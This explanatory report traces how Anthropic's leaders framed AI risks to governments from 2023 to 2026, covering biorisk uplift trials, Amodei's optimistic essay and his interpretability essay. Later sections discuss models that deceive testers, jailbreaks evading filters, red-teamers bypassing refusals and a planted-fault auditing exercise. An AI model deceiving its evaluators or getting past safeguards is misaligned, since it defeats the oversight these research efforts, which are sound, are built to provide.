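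"Extinction" is a stronger word than any Anthropic had used in *Core Views*, which described the worst outcomes as "catastrophic", "dire" or "disastrous". But signing the new statement committed nobody to anything. Fortune (2023) observed that it dispensed with "that contentious pause business", and that its signatories included many leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter. The statement also doesn't specify how extinction would come about, so someone who feared uncontrollable AI and someone who feared an AI-designed virus could both have signed it. By signing, Anthropic's leaders warned of a more severe outcome than before without giving any one danger more prominence.

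## Testimony and statements to governments, 2023–2026

Eight weeks after signing the statement on extinction, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the misuse of biology was the danger that most deserved its attention. *Core Views*, published in March 2023, had not mentioned biological weapons. Over the three years after his testimony, he and his colleagues addressed governments repeatedly, and they chose a different risk to put first depending on the occasion. The evidence also changed during that time, but the audience explains that choice better.

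### The Senate hearing of July 2023

The subcommittee met on 25 July 2023 to prepare legislation on AI. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them:

- Short-term risks already existed or were about to. They included bias, loss of privacy, factual errors and propaganda.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, particularly through biology. The same skills could shift the balance of power between nations.
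- Long-term risks would come with systems that act in the world on their own. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity as a whole.

Job losses, he added, didn't fit neatly into any of the three.

He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, where he saw an alarming mix of imminence and severity. The long-term risks were "at least potentially real", he wrote, but too abstract and distant to make policy for easily. He thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, by dealing with nearer dangers as practice. He was advising the senators on what a legislature could usefully do, not ranking biological weapons as the worse danger. By his own description, the worst case for loss of control was more severe.

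His answers to questions also weaken the argument from timing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said twice that truly autonomous AI might arrive not much later than the biological danger. If the gap was that short, timing alone can't explain why he gave biological risk nearly all his prepared remarks and loss of control only a few sentences. It probably mattered more that he had a new study of biology to present and nothing comparable on loss of control.

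The senators were willing to hear about loss of control. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened with the public's fear of a machine out of control and later asked about AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own. Another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said most of his work over the past decade had been on keeping power over entities more powerful than people. So Amodei wasn't simply telling the chair what he wanted to hear. But senators also spent much of the afternoon on deepfakes, Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwanese chips and the pay of contract workers in Kenya. A concrete danger with a date would stand out among so many subjects. Near the end, Amodei said that, "to focus people's minds on the biorisks", he would target 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

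Amodei also used the national security framing to defend Anthropic. *Core Views* had justified building frontier models on the grounds that safety research needed them. In his Senate testimony, Amodei first argued that if the United States gave up the technology, it would be handing it to adversaries with different values, a reason *Core Views* had not listed. He then repeated a version of the safety research argument.

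He made three requests:

- Secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, so that the United States keeps its lead and bad actors don't get the technology.
- Make new models pass safety tests during development and before release. Misuse that threatens national security would have top priority, though the tests could also measure whether a system can escape control.
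- Pay for research on testing itself, because nobody could yet find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. He suggested that NIST, the US standards agency, oversee the work.

He wanted laws because he doubted that careful companies could solve the problem alone. Others could build their own model, steal one, or adapt a powerful one that somebody had released openly.

The second request would have constrained Anthropic the most. Amodei warned that strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped companies would race to pass the tests instead. The warning appeared in a sub-point on the fifth page of his written testimony, and he left it out of his spoken opening. Three years before he asked the industry to slow down, he was telling lawmakers that safety might require a slowdown, but as a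 possible side effect of testing rather than a goal.

### The biology study

Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people can't get from Google or textbooks, and this helps protect the public. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. Amodei told the Senate that AI could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that it would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

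Anthropic published a short account the next day, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model through a private interface, without the monitoring that covers public users, and had learned how to get around its refusals. The model seldom gave expert-level answers in most areas, but in some it often did, and larger models appeared more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing fairly fast. Changing the model's training and filtering its answers had reduced the harmful output, and the company had added both measures to its public model.

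The public could check almost none of this because Anthropic did not publish the questions, the scores, the experts' names or the areas in which the model did well. It called the details highly sensitive, which is a fair reason to withhold them, since a list of the steps AI can help with would be useful to an attacker. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that the officials he had already briefed found the results disquieting, but he did not name those officials, and their reaction gives outsiders little evidence about the results.

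Anthropic had apparently not yet measured the speedup from AI compared with a search engine, which it listed among the important experiments it still wanted to run. The claim that AI gave an attacker more than the internet did was therefore a judgement by experts who had used the model, without a control group.

The forecast had even weaker support. Amodei told the Senate that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This range is very wide, and it doesn't show how much growth a model would need before it could guide someone through making a weapon. Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation",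 but Anthropic's researchers had warned in 2022 that particular abilities can appear suddenly. In November 2023, Amodei himself told governments that it was very difficult to predict when AI would acquire specific skills, and gave the ability to construct biological weapons as his example.

### What later experiments found

Anthropic later ran some of the missing comparisons. In March 2025 it reported that its newest model had given novices some help with tasks related to weapons, but that even the best AI-assisted plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Six months later, it reported stronger results in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants in these trials had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed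 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

A plan that looks good on paper may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot in 2024 and found no sign that Claude helped, although all the participants did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. The pilot had only eight participants, so it could show very little. Small samples were a common weakness, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites earlier studies with groups of 8 to 10 people as an example. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, alongside Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

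Those two organisations funded the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), so this is very probably the study Anthropic meant. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction in the methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

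Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not significant. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it got further through almost every stage. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

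The trial is a useful check on the Senate forecast because it took place two years after the hearing, at the start of Amodei's window. Even without filters, the models of mid-2025 clearly didn't supply everything these novices lacked. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The designers also cautioned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since users are becoming more skilled and models are improving.

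Other evidence is less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a study of biology tasks done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published before Hong and colleagues reported their results, called the evidence that AI helps in the real world mixed.

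Anthropic later made a stronger claim in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged, however, that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial of undergraduates can't refute this claim, because the claim is about well-resourced groups. The 2023 warning now looks right about the direction of change but probably gave too early a date, at least for novices working in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

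### Two statements from late 2023

In November 2023 Amodei spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had issued two months earlier. He said the policy sorts models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He placed existing models at level 2. A model reaches level 3 when it becomes useful in practice for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The risk of AI escaping human control is introduced at level 4, which Anthropic had not yet rigorously defined.

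Loss of control was slightly more prominent in this statement than in July, when Amodei had treated it as a distant problem to approach indirectly. It was now covered by a company policy, and a remedy had been outlined. At level 4, Anthropic would probably have to understand a model's internal workings well enough to make a positive case that it was safe. Amodei still put misuse first, though an international audience might have preferred a different order. This supports the explanation that he chose the order because of the evidence. However, both statements relied on the same unpublished biology study, so the second adds no independent support.

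Five weeks later Jared Kaplan submitted *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) to a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". He gave the same two reasons for concern as *Core Views*, in the same order: the difficulty of controlling very capable systems, then the disruption that rapid progress would bring. He mentioned biological weapons only as an example of misuse in his summary of the scaling policy. Loss of control was again the first concern, and most of the research he described was meant to prevent it.

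Kaplan was also much calmer than Amodei. He wrote twice that existing systems posed no "imminent concern", while Amodei had warned in July of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. The two positions are compatible, because Kaplan was describing the models of 2023 and Amodei their successors. But a senator who read only Kaplan's statement would have had little idea that the company's chief executive was asking for urgent action on biology.

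It is hard to find a discovery between July and December that would justify the switch. Much of the rest of Kaplan's statement also closely follows *Core Views*, so he may have reused the company's standard account because it fit the forum's title. Anthropic seems to have had two accounts of the danger in 2023, an older one about alignment and a newer one about biology, and to have used whichever suited the meeting.

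### 2025: democracies and their rivals

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity", as the Washington research institute CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit*. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* now listed competition between countries before the dangers of the technology itself. The three topics he said needed more urgency were, in order, keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic transition.

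Economic disruption had also become more prominent. In July 2023 it was a note beneath the three categories of risk, and now it had its own heading, three months before the interview that made Amodei's prediction about office jobs famous. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* quotes him warning that AI could be "highly disruptive" and asking for policies to share its economic benefits. He also wanted governments to take the modest step of monitoring the economic effects of AI already in use.

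Anthropic's March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan began with testing models for national security risks, then covered chip export controls, security at AI companies, energy supply, government use of AI and preparation for economic effects. It had no separate heading for loss of control. In June, Jack Clark testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and argued for export controls and government testing of models. The committee's remit all but required him to give China a prominent place in his testimony.

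The evidence fits this sequence only in part. Putting national security tests first made sense in March, when Anthropic had just found that its newest model gave novices some help. But the company's findings on biology grew stronger throughout 2025, and if they had determined the order, biological weapons should have stayed first, as in 2023. In Paris, Amodei ranked keeping democracies in the lead above biological weapons. Securing America's lead had already been part of his first request to the Senate. The politics had changed most. The administration that took office in January 2025 cared more about beating China than about safety rules.

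Amodei tried more openly to suit Washington in October 2025. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making the most of uses that help people, such as medical breakthroughs. He may well have believed this, since he had already told the Senate that AI could speed up the treatment of disease. But he spent most of that 2023 statement on the dangers.

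### September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council, where Clark had spoken in July 2023. The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI companies had told the council the technology could be a risk to all. That message suited a body in which China and Russia hold vetoes better than an appeal to keep democracies in the lead would have. It also matched Amodei's own views, since he had called for the whole industry to slow down eleven days earlier.

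Six days after the briefing, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, the accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, and it has no legal force. Those measures could apply to almost any risk, so signing the accord is little evidence of how Anthropic ranks different risks. The accord is also much weaker than the law Amodei asked the Senate for in 2023, which would have kept models off the market until they passed safety tests. Amodei may still have wanted such a law, since signing a voluntary agreement doesn't rule out supporting a binding one.

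## Amodei's optimistic essay of October 2024

Fifteen months after he warned the Senate that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how much good AI could do. He predicted that, if everything went right, very capable AI could defeat most diseases and help lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of its arrival. He wrote almost nothing about losing control of AI, and nothing about weapons of mass destruction. An interview he gave the following month makes it fairly clear that his views on the risks had not changed.

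### A country of geniuses

Amodei begins by specifying the kind of AI he has in mind. He avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and writes instead of "powerful AI". This is a model, probably similar in form to those of 2024, with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
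- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment.
- Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
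- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could exist as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and he set timing aside to ask what would happen once it existed. His January 2026 essay on risk starts from the same definition.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would change very little. He borrows from economics to argue that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, some data doesn't exist yet, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and clinical trials take years. Over time, a sufficiently intelligent AI could find ways around many of these limits,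 but not around the laws of physics.

He works this through most carefully for biology, in which he trained. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

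Amodei acknowledges that the factor of ten is a guess. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realized it could be used for gene editing. Both facts suggest that more talent would speed up discovery, but they don't show by how much.

His forecasts cover five areas, and he becomes less sure of himself after the first two.

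| Area | What he thinks could happen within 5–10 years of powerful AI | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years | The details will almost certainly prove wrong |
| Neuroscience and mind | Cures for most mental illness, and better mood and focus for everyone | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder to treat |
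| Economic development and poverty | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries; in a "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year | Corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse the technology |
| Peace and governance | Stronger democracies, fairer courts and better public services | He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, even if AI could do the projects better | The economy will eventually need a new design, and nobody has a good one |

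The forecast of a doubled human lifespan has the weakest support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75. But he concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing ageing would require quite different methods.

### Why he wrote it

Amodei gave four reasons for having talked mostly about risk. He thought warnings did more good, because market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. In his view, an AI company that dwells on the benefits can sound like a propagandist. He disliked how some AI leaders talked as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought the science-fiction tone of most writing about radical AI futures made people take it less seriously.

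These reasons still applied in October 2024, and Amodei expected that he and Anthropic would keep talking a lot about risk. But he argued that fear was not enough to motivate people and that "we need hope as well". That November, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that people who talk only about risks end up thinking only about risks. He also complained that investors and AI companies constantly praised the technology but rarely explained what they were excited about. He thought a specific account of the benefits would be more useful coming from someone on "the risk side".

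In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he had wanted the essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both AI's enthusiasts and its safety advocates had failed to do. This purpose dates from the essay itself, where he wrote of needing something to fight for. In 2025 he gave a more personal reason for his interest in AI's benefits: his father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years (Fortune, 2025).

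An AI company risks nothing by describing how AI could cure cancer, and the description may well please its investors, so the essay is poor evidence of conviction. Amodei acknowledged the problem, writing that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. He also partly broke his other rules by discussing a science-fiction novel at the end, for which he apologises in a footnote, and by calling the future he describes "a thing of transcendent beauty".

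### The risks that remain in the text

Amodei mentions loss of control in only part of one sentence. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in brackets that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He discusses recursive self-improvement only in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but that the effect on the wider world will be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit it.

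The essay does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is striking because it begins with biology, and the skills Amodei wants AI to use against disease are close to those he had warned the Senate about. He comes closest in his forecast about infectious disease, where the word "natural" excludes engineered diseases, perhaps deliberately.

The seizure of power is much more prominent. In the section on peace and governance, Amodei warns that AI will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, and writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". His remedy for this risk, a coalition of democracies that gets ahead of its rivals in AI, is also the most developed in the essay.

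Amodei discusses economic disruption in the last of the five areas. He argues that AI will at first make workers more valuable, because if it can do 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and get far more done. In the long run, though, AI will become so capable and cheap that people will no longer benefit in this way, and most may have nothing to contribute to the economy. He mentions a universal basic income but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. He says the section is short because he lacks clear answers, not because he takes the subject lightly. The section doesn't include a date or an estimate of job losses, but he gave both seven months later in his interview with Axios.

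Amodei's essay gives dictators and unemployment far more prominence than rogue AI or biological weapons, but this does not mean he feared them more. He asks what the world might look like if everything goes right, which assumes that developers have already brought AI under control. Autocracy and unemployment could still follow in that world, because an AI that works as intended could serve a dictator or replace a workforce.

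### Whether he had become less worried

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody should take the essay to mean he was "no longer worried about the risks", and that the risks and benefits came from the same abilities. He said the essay was "not a change in how seriously I take the risks", though it might be a change in how he talked about them.

He then named what he considered perhaps the two biggest risks, both almost absent from the essay. One was catastrophic misuse, above all with biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, which could kill thousands or even millions of people. He argued that few people have ever been both highly skilled and eager to do something horrific, since an expert with a good career has a great deal to lose, and that AI could remove that protection by giving anyone the skill. The other was autonomy risk, which worried him more as people trusted AI with larger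 tasks, perhaps one day including running a company. He said that things had "proceeded apace" on the biological danger he had described to the Senate, and that he would not be surprised if a model reached level 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy in 2025.

Amodei's assurance that he was still worried is weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supports it. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in the same month as the essay. Amodei's interest in forecasting the effects of AGI wasn't new either. In *AI #86*, an issue of his newsletter from that October, Mowshowitz quotes Catherine Olsson, who worked with Amodei in 2016. When she asked her colleagues then what would happen if they succeeded in building AGI, some had no idea, while Amodei offered her long documents he had already written about it.

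Amodei sounded somewhat more hopeful about loss of control than Anthropic had in 2023. *Core Views* had treated it as a real possibility that nobody could control a system more capable than people. Amodei compared the problem to making aircraft or drugs safe, and said he didn't think there was "any big thing we're missing". In the same interview, however, he expected later models to be clever enough to deceive the people testing them, so he may have been confident of eventual success without thinking the danger was smaller.

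Amodei's attitude to speed contrasts more clearly with his September 2026 call for the industry to slow down. He told Fridman that Anthropic was trying to prevent the risks, but not "because we want to slow it down". He also said that extrapolating the existing curve of progress put the arrival of powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, although he called that method totally unscientific and thought a mild delay was most likely.

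### Responses

Some people who worried about AI welcomed the essay. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, loved the vision and said people should work hard to make it real. Mowshowitz thought the essay was mostly good, and important as a reminder of the potential benefits, but complained that Amodei "assumes a can opener". The phrase comes from a joke about an economist stranded with tinned food, who solves the problem by assuming he has a can opener. The essay assumes AI that does what people want, and Mowshowitz worried that readers would forget this assumption and take the good outcome for the likely one. He also thought the discussion of democracy made little sense without an account of how people had kept control, because the method would largely determine who ended up in charge.

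Oliver Habryka, who had already doubted Anthropic's plans in 2023, was harsher. He compared the essay to a description of the wonderful things people could do with nuclear explosions if they could shape them at will. He wrote that building the bomb isn't the hard part, and that nobody knew how to control AI powerful enough to produce the results Amodei described. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objected mainly to the proposed coalition of democracies, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

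Liron Shapira, another critic, accused Amodei of reducing an intractable problem to "almost a footnote". Critch replied that the essay was not a distraction, because people building AI needed to know what future they were fighting for. He agreed, though, that it was not the best reading for someone writing AI laws. He was 97% confident that the control problem was tractable, but gave a 25% chance that nobody would solve it. Mowshowitz found the 97% figure absurd and pointed out that Anthropic had expressed far more uncertainty.

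Shapira's description of the text is accurate, but Amodei never claimed that the control problem was solved or easy. He wrote that he didn't know whether the world he described was realistic. The fairer complaint is that he gave no odds. He said that cancer might fall by 95% if all went well, but not how likely he thought that was.

Other readers argued about the speed of change, which affects the risks too because faster change leaves less time to correct mistakes. The economist Tyler Cowen expected slower progress because human failings and institutions would get in the way. Amodei told Fridman that he had some sympathy with this view, but had seen a few determined people in both companies and governments overcome the inertia once they could point to a competitor who was ahead.

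Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could achieve if people removed the biggest dangers. Amodei had predicted in a footnote that some readers would find his forecasts tame, but wrote that "tame is good from a societal perspective" because society can absorb only so much change at once. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objected that a forecaster should say what he thinks is true, not what would be good for society to hear. Amodei argued that people who expected everything to change within days were ignoring physics, complexity and human institutions. He said that even a completely unaligned AI that could get around every human obstacle "would have trouble" moving that fast. An AI that people would want, he said, would move more slowly still because it would have to obey human laws.

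## Amodei's April 2025 essay on interpretability

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on 24 April 2025, six months after *Machines of Loving Grace*, which mentioned misaligned AI in only part of a sentence. The new essay was largely about how to detect it. Amodei argued that nobody can rule out dangerous behaviour in a system nobody understands. He wrote that researchers had recently begun to see inside such systems, but that very capable AI might arrive before they had learned to do it well. Gülen (2025) reported the company's new target in an article headlined *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

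### Why a trained model is opaque

Amodei borrowed Olah's saying that language models are grown more than they are built. A video game character says a line because a programmer wrote the instruction, whereas a language model's developers choose only a general design, training data and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of parameters little by little until the model predicts text well. Nobody picks the individual values, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the model produces one word rather than another.

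The obvious place to look for an explanation is a model's neurons, small units that each turn their inputs into a number. Between 2014 and 2020, Olah and others found neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things. One detected cars, partly by using signals from neurons that detected wheels below the car's body. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found some neurons like this, but the vast majority each responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

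They attributed the jumble to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if one concept activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and a third activates both. This code is ambiguous when the first two concepts occur together. But a given passage involves only a tiny share of the concepts a model has learned, so the extra capacity is usually worth the occasional ambiguity. Researchers call these concepts features.

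Anthropic found features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of features from a very large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original from the sum. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt version. It also penalises using many features at once, which favours features that each match a single concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, Anthropic found over 30 million features, including one for genres of music that express discontent, and used an AI system to help label them. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the 30 million a small fraction of the total.

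### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another, to learn how a model gets from a question to an answer. A list of active features doesn't explain this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have identified the state and then its capital, or repeated a similar sentence from its training data.

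To find out, they built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku with 30 million features in place of many of its neurons. They then drew a graph of which features had influenced which. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated others that prepared the model to name a capital. Both paths led to features that made the model more likely to say "Austin".

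The graph described the copy, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital mostly intact, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They concluded that Haiku works in two steps here, although it also uses a memorised shortcut.

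This is good evidence about one sentence. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They warned that even these examples captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### The case for a brain scan

Amodei traced several dangers to the opacity of AI models. Developers who can't see how a model works can't predict when it will act against their intentions. They can test its behaviour, but a deceptive model would behave well during tests. He compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Opacity also deprives the public debate of evidence. Nobody had caught a model having power-hungry thoughts in a realistic setting, so the case for worrying rested on theoretical arguments. Some people found these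 compelling and others found them laughable, and Amodei said he could sympathise with both.

Amodei made a similar argument about misuse. Companies filter dangerous answers, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the filters, and a company can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If the company could see inside the model, it might be able to block whole classes of jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

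Amodei proposed a check-up for models, like a brain scan, that would very likely find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again. He thought such scans would probably be a key part of testing models at level 4 of Anthropic's scaling policy.

The scan is useful only if it stays independent of training. In a footnote, Amodei compared it to an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. If developers trained a model to produce good scan results, it might learn to produce them without becoming safer. He therefore advised great hesitation about training on interpretability results, and warned that even using a scan too often to guide changes to a model would gradually make the scan less useful.

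### The auditing experiment

Amodei admitted that a gap remained between understanding circuits and making a model safer. His main evidence that researchers could close it was a recent exercise at Anthropic. A "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment fault, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Amodei's illustration of such a fault was a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of these used interpretability tools productively.

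The design was sensible because the organisers knew the right answer and could mark the teams' work. But the essay doesn't give the number of teams or their success rate, or compare teams that had the tools with teams that didn't. The result therefore shows that the tools can contribute to a successful audit, but not that the teams needed them. The blue teams also knew there was a fault to find. An auditor examining a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide when to stop looking. Amodei claimed only that the exercise had given Anthropic some practical experience and that the methods still had to scale.

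### Two timetables and a target

Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current path, could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He still thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, people would run a "country of geniuses" for three to nine years before they could examine it properly. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

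Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years earlier than Amodei's forecast for dependably diagnosing very advanced AI. He didn't explain the difference, but detecting "most" problems is a lower standard, so the two dates may refer to different achievements. The standard is also vague, since a scan could meet it while missing skilled deception, the fault he was most concerned about.

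He asked other people to help in several ways:

- Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into interpretability. Anthropic would try to use it for commercial advantage, he added, and competitors who disliked that idea should invest too.
- Academics and independent researchers should join the field, especially neuroscientists, who would find data from artificial networks far easier to collect than data from brains.
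- Governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the scans themselves, because the methods were so immature that a law could not say what to do.
- Democracies should restrict chip exports to China, partly to gain a year or two in which interpretability could catch up.

None of this would have burdened Anthropic much. It already had a leading interpretability team, and the essay advertised jobs on it. Amodei recommended the measures as good ideas in their own right with few meaningful downsides. Slowing down would have been a greater burden, and he considered it almost hopeless. In a footnote he compared it to trying to stop a freight train with a toe, and thought it would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He didn't think such evidence existed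 yet, and thought interpretability was the most likely source of it.

In the essay, Amodei presented the danger differently than he had in 2023, when he told the Senate that the long-term risks from autonomous AI were so abstract that it was hard to make policy for them. He now discussed misalignment before misuse, and treated misalignment as a measurement problem with a research programme and a target date. *Core Views* had called interpretability a "big, risky bet", but Amodei felt that researchers were "on the verge of cracking" it.

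### Whether interpretability can give reliable assurance

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He had once believed that interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer did. He argued that people rightly distrust tests of behaviour but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors in existing tools make it hard to draw confident conclusions even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. Showing that a model isn't deceptive is harder still, because a researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

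He recommended combining several imperfect methods. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or edit that reasoning to convince the model that it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt a model to misbehave. Interpretability would add a signal that fails for different reasons. For early dangerous systems, he thought reading the chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further and argued that almost any goal, especially addressing deception, was probably better pursued without interpretability.

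Commenters on Nanda's post questioned both halves of his argument. One proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations covered at most about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. A third suggested that developers may not need to find every deceptive circuit if they can tell whether the overall level of deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That seems more attainable, though it assumes that the part they measure is representative of the whole.

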